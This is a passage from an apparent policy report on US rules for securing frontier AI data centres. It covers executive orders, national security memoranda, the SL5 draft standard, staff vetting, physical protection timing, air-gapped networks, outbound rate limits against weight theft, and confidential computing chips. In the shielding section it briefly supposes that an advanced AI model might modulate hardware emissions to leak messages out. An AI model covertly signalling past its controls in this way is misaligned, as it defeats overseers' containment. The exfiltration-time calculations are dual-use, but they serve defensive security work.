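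Officials appear to have produced the framework but have not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), written a few days after the deadline, described a reported 30-day review during which submitted models would stay in high-security environments. The order also sets cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions on the government's access. These conditions protect the model while officials examine it, but they do not cover the campus where the developer trained it or the sites where it will later run for customers. If a review involves handing over the weights, it also creates another copy to guard.

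Smaller developers have complained about the secrecy, according to Fortune, and companies that work with openly published weights do not know whether they can submit a model. That uncertainty hardly affects the risk of theft, because anyone can download those weights. The secrecy is a bigger problem for judging federal policy, because outsiders cannot check whether the "high-security environments" would meet any particular level on RAND's scale.

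Under a clause that often comes up in arguments about regulation, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them. The clause limits what agencies can do under that section, but it does not forbid a security rule for data centres, which would regulate a site rather than the release of a model, and it could not stop Congress from passing one.

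The order's criminal provisions apply most widely. They direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Laws against computer intrusion protect every private data centre in the country, with or without a federal contract, but they bind the intruder, and an owner commits no offence under them by leaving a data centre poorly secured.

### NSPM-11

Three days later the president signed a memorandum on AI in the "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run or use national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly meant to get the best commercial models into military and intelligence use quickly, but it also sets terms for the vendors that supply them. Four of its provisions are relevant to data centres.

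Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for computing in coordination with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses. The section does not specify who would own the facilities or what the requirements would be, and the test range depends on Congress funding it. The provision is meant to get the security agencies enough secure computing of their own, so it would affect a private campus only if the government chose to buy or rent capacity there.

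Section 4(c) is the one aimed at private companies. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The memorandum gives examples of what a partnership might involve:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the AI systems
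- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers

The memorandum also singles out malicious distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers.

The list is good for a company that wants help, and it includes the kind of support that RAND thought SL5 would require. Its weakness is that it covers only "willing" companies. Free intelligence and expertise make protection cheaper, which partly offsets developers' incentive to spend too little on it. But they do nothing about a company that would rather have its engineers work on other things, and such a company is also less likely to volunteer.

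Section 5(e), which also had a deadline of 3 October, orders a joint strategy on AI risk, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise". The Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and the NSA lead it, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury take part. Its goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it covers more than theft. The baseline is for the government, but a private company would have to follow the practices if an agency wrote them into its contract.

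The next provision, 5(f), has received less attention and may prove more useful. It orders the development of standard methods for testing AI used in national security, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet their requirements. These methods could supply part of the compliance test that RAND's levels lack, at least for government systems.

None of these results appears to be public two to three months after they were due, though agencies may still have met the deadlines. The memorandum calls for officials to publish the strategy under section 5(e) after a White House review, but it does not mention publishing the roadmap or the partnerships, and it provides for a classified annex to the memorandum itself. A company might already be receiving help under section 4(c) without either side announcing it. The delay in publishing the baseline practices is stronger evidence of a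 missed deadline, since private operators could have adopted them.

### June to September 2026: classified systems and a voluntary pact

NSPM-12, issued a week after NSPM-11, covers national security systems in general and applies directly to some private data centres. According to The National Law Review, cloud companies accredited to host these systems must prepare to submit their systems' baseline settings to the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets the rules, within 120 days. Contractors that operate such systems for an agency must keep an inventory of them, update it every year and make it available to the government. The committee must issue guidance on cloud security for each level of classification. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* notes that the memorandum is coordinated with the computing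 roadmap in NSPM-11.

Firms that do classified work are subject to detailed, binding rules. But these rules apply only to the classified system, so a campus that hosts one in a single hall may have many other halls that the rules don't cover.

The administration took a different, voluntary approach to developers as a group. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls, and concludes that the country will stick to self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the plan includes protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump intends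 to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

An independent audit would be valuable if it covered the sites, because public estimates of developers' security rely on informed guesses. But the promise is only "morally binding", so breaking it carries no legal penalty. The signatories also don't include Oracle, Crusoe, Microsoft or Amazon, which own or run many of the buildings and servers that the developers use. An audit limited to the developers' own staff and software would miss the fences, the chillers and much of the hardware.

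On the same day, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Later federal documents may therefore say "SI" where earlier ones said "AI".

### The government's own data centres

One federal law set minimum security requirements for data centres in general, but only for those of federal agencies. Congress passed it in 2023, and it expired on 1 October 2026. It directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to write these requirements for cybersecurity, resilience and availability. The law never regulated private AI data centres, so its expiry changed nothing for companies such as OpenAI or Oracle.

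*Federal Data Centers*, published on 18 November 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well 24 large agencies had complied. Of these, 21 had data centres. By August 2026, only four of the 21 had fully met the requirements for information security and physical security, and the other 17 had met them in part. Only two had fully met the availability requirement, and the other 19 had met it in part. Many agencies reported that they met their availability targets but could not show a process for deciding how much downtime they could tolerate.

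GAO judged agencies by their documents, so an agency with poor paperwork may still have good physical security. The "partially" rating covers both agencies that lacked one item and agencies that lacked most of them. The results therefore do not show that 17 agencies have data centres that are easy to break into.

Federal agencies' compliance record bears on how much to expect from a federal mandate. Although the requirements were binding and the agencies answered to the White House office that wrote them, most had still not complied in full after about three years. A rule for private AI data centres would cover more demanding defences at sites the government does not run. Checking compliance would be harder than writing the rule, and someone would need the staff to do it. GAO recommended that Congress renew the 2023 law or replace it with one that takes account of changes such as the spread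 of AI.

A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, encouraged private companies and the government to voluntarily share information about cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the act had expired on 30 January and that Congress was considering renewing it. A lapse makes it harder to build the exchange of incident reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended.

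### Bills in Congress

As of late 2026, Congress is also considering the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, the FRONTIER Act, and a bill to write CAISI into law. These would be binding only if enacted, and their effect on data centres would depend on who has to comply.

A defence act could make a large difference just by setting the deadline that section 1513 lacks, but it would still cover only the Pentagon's contractors unless Congress chose a wider group. Putting CAISI into law would protect it from abolition by a later administration, but it would still have no power to inspect a data centre if the statute gave it only its present work. To fill the gap, an act would have to place a duty on operators or developers themselves and give an agency the authority to enforce it.

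### Who is bound

| Instrument | Who is bound | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Agencies, and through leases the companies building on federal land | Binding, but revoked in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Agencies | Binding on agencies; no security standard for companies |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Nobody | Recommendations to agencies |
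| Defence act, section 1512 (December 2025) | The Pentagon | Binding |
| Defence act, section 1513 (December 2025) | The Pentagon now; its AI contractors once purchasing rules change | Binding |
| Defence act, section 6601 (December 2025) | The NSA | Binding on the NSA; its guidance is voluntary for companies |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Agencies | Binding on agencies; voluntary for developers |
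| NSPM-11, section 4(b) (June 2026) | White House offices and security agencies | Binding on them |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) (June 2026) | Security agencies | Binding on them; voluntary for companies |
| NSPM-11, sections 5(e) and 5(f) (June 2026) | Security agencies | Binding on them |
| NSPM-12 (June 2026) | Agencies, and companies that host or operate national security systems | Binding |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Six companies | Voluntary |
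| Federal data-centre law (2023) | Agencies, for their own sites | Binding until it expired in October 2026 |

People who want stricter rules often say that no general federal security standard binds a private AI data centre that does no government work. The table supports this claim, since every binding entry applies to an agency, a contractor or a tenant of federal land. Secret instructions are unlikely to change this, because a classified annex to a presidential memorandum can direct agencies but cannot, without a statute, create a duty for a company that has no dealings with them.

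Federal rules protect particular things that may be inside a data centre. Health privacy law requires a cloud company to safeguard patient records it stores for a hospital, and anyone shipping advanced chips to China must comply with export controls. Neither rule specifies how an operator should protect model weights or keep a cooling system running during an attack.

The phrase "no government work" describes fewer leading companies than it used to. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11. Those agreements could bring the companies under section 1513 once the Pentagon writes its rule.

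It is unclear how much of a developer's property the rule would then cover. Suppose a developer trains a model at a commercial campus, sells the public access to it from there, and delivers a copy to a classified military network. On a broad reading of section 1513, the campus needs strong protection too, because the weights and training data there are components of a system the Pentagon has acquired. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only the military copy, and a thief could steal the same weights from the campus.

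## What would buildings, guards and staff have to meet?

The Security Level 5 Task Force's draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) sets out in detail how to build, guard and staff an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a leading state, though it is not a federal rule. Philip Reiner leads the Task Force with Thiergart, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 specialists worked on the technical side, including security engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data centre companies. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, with a note that being listed does not signal agreement with the whole draft.

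The Task Force wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, so that its target of 2028 or 2029 remains achievable. Thiergart and colleagues therefore start with whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, special hardware and a vetted workforce. A company cannot rebuild a finished hall in six months, for example. Later versions will add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

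### From the fence inwards

The rules for buildings come mostly from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence (SCIFs). The measurements are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The SL5 draft adopts only an "applicable subset" of these rules, which depends on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods. Two sites that follow the draft could therefore look quite different if their companies fear different threats.

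The outer layers are fences, controls at the building's doors and supervised areas around the core. They are mainly meant to detect an intruder before he reaches the core, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Any machine with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone. Machines in a Black Zone have no such path, and one building can contain both kinds of zone. The rule also covers offices, so a room in San Francisco where engineers log in to the protected network would have to be a Red Zone.

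The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous shell, without gaps around pipes, ducts or cables. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and visible signals. A SCIF wall is less formidable than it sounds. The basic federal design is three layers of 16 mm plasterboard on ordinary studs, with sound insulation between them. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if secrets lie in the open and the site has no outer layer of security. Such a wall slows an intruder and shows the damage afterwards, but it would not stop a truck or a drone. (The federal specification also describes a vault with 20 cm of reinforced concrete.)

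The draft adopts two federal grades of soundproofing. Under the lower grade, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, while under the higher grade even brass music is faint or inaudible. The grades are meant to prevent accidental eavesdropping, not deliberate interception with technical equipment, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. This limits their use in a server hall, because attackers can learn about a computer's activity from its fan power or the noise of its processor, as Lee (2025) describes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*. The soundproofing is better suited to rooms where engineers discuss research methods.

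TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against side-channel leaks through stray radio waves and power use. The draft requires radio shielding around every Red Zone and equipment that smooths the power supply, and it bans wireless devices. Machines that process protected models also need shielded racks, which must cut the power of a stray signal to one ten-billionth across a wide range of frequencies. One reason is that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

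The draft is stricter about shielding than its model, the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which requires radio shielding in a SCIF only if a certified specialist finds it necessary. According to the standard, shielding costs much more to add after construction, which supports the Task Force's decision to deal with it early. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full level of shielding.

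People enter and leave a Red Zone through a small chamber with interlocking doors, often called a mantrap. The entry system checks more than one proof of identity, and sensors detect anyone who tries to slip in behind an authorised person. The federal specification recommends a vestibule only where practical, but it requires automated entry systems to admit an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and to refuse an authorised person no more than once in 1,000.

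Inside, sensors cover every entry point and detect movement. A federal tester walks four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats this around the room. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials.

Guards have 15 minutes to respond at sites with closed storage, where staff lock all secrets in approved safes when they leave. The draft allows 5 minutes for open storage, where secrets stay out in the room. A hall of servers holding weights is closer to open storage, because staff can't lock a running server in a safe. The federal rule allows 15 minutes even for open storage if the site has an outer layer of security. The draft requires outer layers and still allows only 5 minutes, so it is again stricter, unless the 5-minute figure is simply an abbreviated version of the federal rule.

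### Delay against response time

Guards, walls and sensors have to work together. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, explains the rule that nuclear sites use. After the first alarm, the guards must be able to respond before the attacker can finish. Delaying the attacker before that alarm doesn't help, because no guards are on the way yet. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) still teaches this principle as "delay after detection".

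Suppose a saboteur wants to wreck the servers in a Red Zone. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 |
| Cross open ground | 0.5 minutes | 1 |
| Break through the building's outer door | 1.5 minutes | 2.5 |
| Reach the Red Zone | 1 minute | 3.5 |
| Break through the Red Zone door | 3 minutes | 6.5 |
| Wreck the servers | 2.5 minutes | 9 |

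The guards need 5 minutes to check an alarm and reach the servers. Whether they arrive in time depends on which sensor detects the saboteur first.

| First alarm | Time the saboteur still needs | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| As he comes over the fence | 8.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes before he finishes |
| As the outer door gives way | 6.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes before he finishes |
| As the Red Zone door gives way | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes too late |

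The outer door is what Aragon calls the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still gives the guards enough time. If the company makes the Red Zone door twice as strong, the guards gain three minutes if an earlier sensor has raised the alarm, but nothing if the first alarm comes when that door gives way. With a 15-minute response, the guards would be late in every case, and the company would have to add more than 6.5 minutes of delay after the fence. In a SCIF with closed storage, the safe can provide some of that delay.

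The invented times are roughly realistic. A US military design guide, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), describes a sample break-in that takes 8 minutes 39 seconds, including 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence. A fence alone therefore delays an attacker very little, and most of its value comes from the sensor attached to it. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a military handbook, recommends placing critical assets deep inside a building, so that an intruder meets most of the barriers after the first alarm.

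A thief who wants a physical drive also has to carry it out, which gives the guards more time. A saboteur who only wants to stop the site has a much easier job, because many chillers and transformers are outdoors. With the same invented times, he gets over the fence and across the ground in one minute. If he needs two more minutes to wreck a transformer, he finishes before the guards arrive, even if the fence alarm works perfectly. Red Zones protect secrets much better than they protect the power supply. A company worried about sabotage would need barriers around the outdoor equipment, a more distant fence or guards posted nearby.

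Guards who arrive in time must also be able to defeat the attackers. Aragon calls this part of the system "very difficult to measure" and suggests assessing it with expert judgement, computer models and mock attacks.

### Staff

None of these barriers stops a person who is allowed inside. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which grade protection against attackers. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

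| Level | Vetting | Conditions of the job |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | Deeper checks | Much the same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting dual authorisation |
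| SenL-5 | Fresh checks every 13 months | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving |

People at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4 and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present in the zone at all times.

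Dual authorisation is a separate safeguard for actions on the computer system. An operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone. With either safeguard, a foreign service would have to recruit two employees instead of one. Both fail if the two employees collude, so NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs.

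The system imitates federal practice. Agencies decide how closely to vet someone partly by how much damage that person could do in the job, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The draft's disclosure form is called a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire that applicants for a government clearance fill in. But a company can lawfully check the answers against fewer sources than government investigators can. For example, when foreign citizens work on certain SCIFs abroad, the federal specification requires a check of the CIA's records, which no AI company can search.

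A company also cannot obtain security clearances for its staff just because they handle valuable model weights. RAND explains that an applicant must need access to classified information for official duties and that a government agency must sponsor the application. Model weights at a commercial site are normally not classified.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5. They describe their scheme as the strongest that a private company can feasibly run, and leave open whether the government needs to be involved. They suggest it could be involved through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law. They are also unsure how much monitoring is feasible under privacy law in California and Illinois, and how to vet foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equal standard.

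*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, suggests that better screening may need exceptions to employment law and points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for the nuclear industry as a precedent. A clearance doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy, so the two-person rules would still be needed even if the government did all the vetting.

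### The company approves itself

The draft adapts SCIF rules to private sites by replacing classified information with protected models and secrets, and a government clearance with SenL-5. It also replaces the government's accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager, who then decides whether the site complies.

The last substitution matters most because the site security manager could both supervise the work and approve it under the draft. In the federal system, the site security manager oversees the work, but a separate accrediting official approves the design before construction starts. That official or a delegate inspects the finished SCIF, returns at least every five years, and can suspend or revoke the accreditation. If a SCIF cannot meet a rule, the accrediting official must ask the head of the intelligence agency, or a delegate, for a waiver.

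Even a strict and competent chief security officer works for a company that loses money every week a finished hall stands empty. A government official has no such stake in opening on time. Thiergart and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

There was a practical reason to let companies accredit their own data centres. ICD 705 covers sites that intelligence agencies accredit and that handle the most sensitive classified intelligence, according to the Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). A commercial data centre with no such material has no government accreditor under that directive. Self-accreditation lets a company start now, but customers and the public would have only the company's word that a site meets the standard. An outside assessor could reduce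 that problem without a new law, if the company published the result or let others see it.

### From a room to a campus

A typical SCIF is a room or suite where people read, talk and work at computers, though federal rules allow one to fill an entire building. An AI campus, by contrast, can draw hundreds of megawatts, and contractors are often repairing one hall while builders put up the next.

The Red Zone could also be very large. It must hold every machine on the protected network, including those that never handle the weights. If a developer devotes a whole campus to training protected models, most of its halls would have to be Red Zones. It is still undecided whether the machines that handle weights must be in a separate rack, room or building from the rest.

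Several federal rules fit a campus badly:

- **Openings.** The specification asks builders to keep holes in the shell to a minimum, and to fit bars or grilles in most ducts larger than about 25 cm square. A hall full of AI chips needs very large flows of air or water to carry away its heat.
- **Power.** Electrical supplies should enter a SCIF at a single point. That makes them easier to inspect, but if a whole hall depends on that point, one fault or one saboteur could shut it down.
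- **False alarms.** Each alarm zone may produce one false alarm in 30 days. A campus with 200 zones (an invented figure) could stay within that limit and still have six or seven a day, and guards must treat each one as a break-in until they have checked it.
- **Escorts.** Suppose 100 technicians without SenL-5 are working in Red Zones at any time, and one escort can watch four of them. The company needs 25 escorts on duty. It takes about five employees to fill one post around the clock, so it would need about 125 people with the highest level of vetting just to watch others work. These numbers are invented too, but the problem grows with the amount of maintenance.

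The escort rule also creates a security risk because it requires more people to hold SenL-5, which is meant for a small group of custodians. Each added person is another potential recruit for a foreign intelligence service. A company could reduce the need for escorts by placing pumps, power equipment and other parts that often need repair outside the Red Zone, but it would have to plan this before construction.

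Under the federal system, an accrediting official can accept a different method that protects at least as well as the written rule, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center expects this to be possible for most rules. A large campus would need many such exceptions, and under the draft the company's own security chief would grant them. Self-accreditation is therefore a bigger weakness at a campus than for a single room built exactly to the specification.

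Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705, possibly with additional rules specifically for AI data centres. They leave open how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. An update could keep the principles of a continuous shell, early detection and controlled entry, while setting new limits for ducts, power connections, alarms and maintenance crews.

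Nobody has yet shown that the result would work at full scale. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. The proposal starts with a government feasibility study, then moves to small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and only then to full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart's team has begun similar work, building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI developers, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

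## What would networks, chips and equipment have to meet?

Guards cannot stop someone from stealing over the network, so the Security Level 5 Task Force's draft also sets rules for networks, chips and suppliers. Many of the unsolved engineering problems are in these areas.

The federal government has begun similar work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST and CAISI, lists the threats to the computers in an AI data centre and gives basic recommendations. It cites the AI Action Plan's call for standards, but Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines and write that no established standard exists yet. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. The SL5 draft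 is still the most detailed public set of requirements.

### A network inside a network

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and uses its protected models. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, an arrangement called an air gap. It can cover several sites, such as two data centres and an office, if each meets the same rules.

The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold the machines that need to read the weights directly to train a model, run it or examine its inner workings. Other work, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, stays in the wider network. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

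Enclave machines run only approved programs. Engineers test each program and then sign it by attaching a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anyone alters the program. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside an enclave, so researchers can't type in commands and run them there. A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious component called torchtriton among the software that PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, depends on. A careless reviewer could have signed that too, so the protection depends on how well programs are tested.

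Under the NSA's "Rule of Two", traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, made by different companies, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data. Both devices must have passed testing at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption equipment. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryptor, but only the government and its contractors can get it. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone also need a hardened conduit or an alarm, even if the traffic is encrypted. A SCIF needs this only for unencrypted traffic.

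The last safeguard, meant to work even if all the others fail, is hardware at the edge of the enclave that limits how many bits can leave each second. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't send the weights out quickly. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outbound traffic for this purpose. The paper also suggests requiring every message leaving the server to match an incoming request. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security sites.

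### How low would the limit have to be?

The SL5 draft gives no figure for the limit, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. The time a theft would take, in seconds, is the size of the weights in bits divided by the number of bits that can leave per second.

If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes, the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 185 days, so the company has much longer to notice.

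Suppose the model also serves customers and writes a million tokens a second in total. At four bytes per token, the answers need 32 megabits a second. A link that fast could carry the weights out in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

This assumes that the thief uses the whole link continuously. Customers would then get no answers for most of a week and would complain. If the thief can use only a tenth of the link without anyone noticing, the theft takes 58 days.

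It also assumes that the thief takes the weights uncompressed. Developers commonly compress models by a factor of two to four, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small model by a factor of about 16 with little loss of ability. Nobody has shown publicly that this works as well on a frontier model, but a cautious defender would allow for it.

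| Outbound limit | Full size | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 32 megabits a second | 5.8 days | 35 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

If the company wants a theft to take at least a year even if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, it has to set the limit at about 32 kilobits a second. That is enough for roughly 1,000 tokens a second, a thousandth of what the customers in this example need. Spreading the customers over more enclaves doesn't help much, because a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different part of the weights from each.

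A company can also send out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the "thinking" text a model writes before its answer, combining results inside the enclave, or sending only a general plan for a less capable model to carry out.

Compressing the answers also helps. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to predict the text, so that predictable words take up fewer bits. Earlier methods of this kind shrink ordinary text to about a tenth of its size. If the large model first rewrites its answer more briefly, the result is about 3 per cent of the original size. The example's 32 megabits a second would fall to about 1, and stealing the full-size weights would again take about six months. This method requires extra computing and slightly changes the answers.

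The same researchers tried a more extreme method, in which a small model sends a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the enclave. On standard tests, this fixed 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right. However, when the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests and better on two. Much of the gain therefore came from the small model revising its answer without outside help, so ten bits are not yet a substitute for a full answer.

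Under the SL5 draft, customers couldn't reach a protected model, because its network has no outside connections. A developer that sells access to the same model would need another copy elsewhere with weaker protection, and a thief would go after that copy. The draft therefore suits a model the developer uses only internally, such as one that automates AI research. The limit would still matter there, because automated researchers also produce a lot of text that has to leave the enclave.

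An outbound limit protects weights only because they are so large. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for tolerating very slow leaks because doing so makes the other defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years to leak, and those of the trillion-parameter model above would take about a century. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second, and a research method that fits into a few lines of code wouldn't take much longer.

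### What the chips must do

Each AI chip sits in a server that an ordinary processor, the host, controls. An intruder who takes over the host can normally read the chip's memory, including any weights in it. Confidential computing is the industry's name for hardware that protects data while a computer is using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the job into protecting customers' data and protecting the model. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

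The SL5 draft requires the chip to keep the weights safe even if the host is under an attacker's control. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which gives it an identity that nobody can copy. The host can't read the key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed, and it records what it loaded.
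3. The chip signs that record and sends it to whoever holds the key to the weights. This is called attestation. The keyholder releases the key only if the chip is genuine and its software is approved.
4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory before decrypting them.
5. Chips working together encrypt everything they send to one another.
6. The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host read them.

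The weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so someone holding the chip could try to read them directly. The draft therefore requires the computing cores and memory to be protected against physical tampering. This could include wiping the data when a sensor detects tampering.

Some of this technology is already on sale. Nvidia publishes a design that combines secure areas in the host processor with its Hopper or Blackwell AI chips. Nvidia says that in a related system, encrypted memory keeps the host from reading the model weights, and the software gets the decryption keys only after attestation.

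Thiergart and colleagues find three shortcomings in current products. First, Blackwell chips rely on the secure area in the host processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Second, commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks, such as one by a bribed technician with the right tools. Third, an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to leak data. A chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design does. A developer could instead use only large blocks of code that it has checked in advance, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's work harder.

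*CloakLM* (2026) argues that when a model runs on someone else's hardware, confidential computing protects its weights in transit but does too little once they are in the chip's memory, where common software stores them in large, orderly blocks. It proposes scattering and shuffling the weights. This would make it harder to reconstruct them from stolen memory, but it wouldn't stop anyone from reading that memory, so isolation would still be needed.

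Chip makers have to add these features during design, which takes years. A developer that wants SL5 in 2028 may now have little influence over the chips it can buy by then, and Thiergart's team lists the supply of suitable chips as an open question. In Gekker and colleagues' survey of leaders and experts on priorities for AI security, confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which nobody has yet developed, ranked eighth.

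Chips also matter for integrity. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed a graphics chip's memory and made a model much less accurate. They also warn about faulty chips that give wrong results without an error message. Checking results on a second chip would catch both problems, but it takes computing power that the developer would rather use for training.

### RAND's design for running models only

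*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026), published in August, takes a different approach. It describes sites that would run finished models, which is called inference, but would not train any. RAND designed them from the start to meet SL5, with three main technical protections.

Partitioning divides the system into strictly separate parts so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the rest. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In a simple version, one end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other has only a sensor. Because the sensor can't send light, an intruder can't open a return path by changing settings, as they could with a firewall.

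A site that answers questions needs one link for the questions and another for the answers, and the outbound link could still carry model weights. Traffic between the parts therefore needs strict control. For this, RAND relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design obeys its written rules. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but it doesn't cover a rule that nobody wrote down or a chip that someone altered in the factory. Small, simple components are also much easier to verify, which is one reason RAND wants features kept to a minimum.

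Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, take one-way links further. In their design, a terminal runs the model itself, receives data by broadcast or through a diode, and has no way to send anything back. This closes the network route out, but every terminal needs its own copy of the model, so a thief could steal a terminal instead. The design makes more sense for a small model than for a frontier model. (The authors have applied for a patent on parts of it.)

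*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a slide deck by Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young, gives some of the reasoning behind designs like RAND's. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the site could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. The site also works only intermittently, so its users have to accept delays. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

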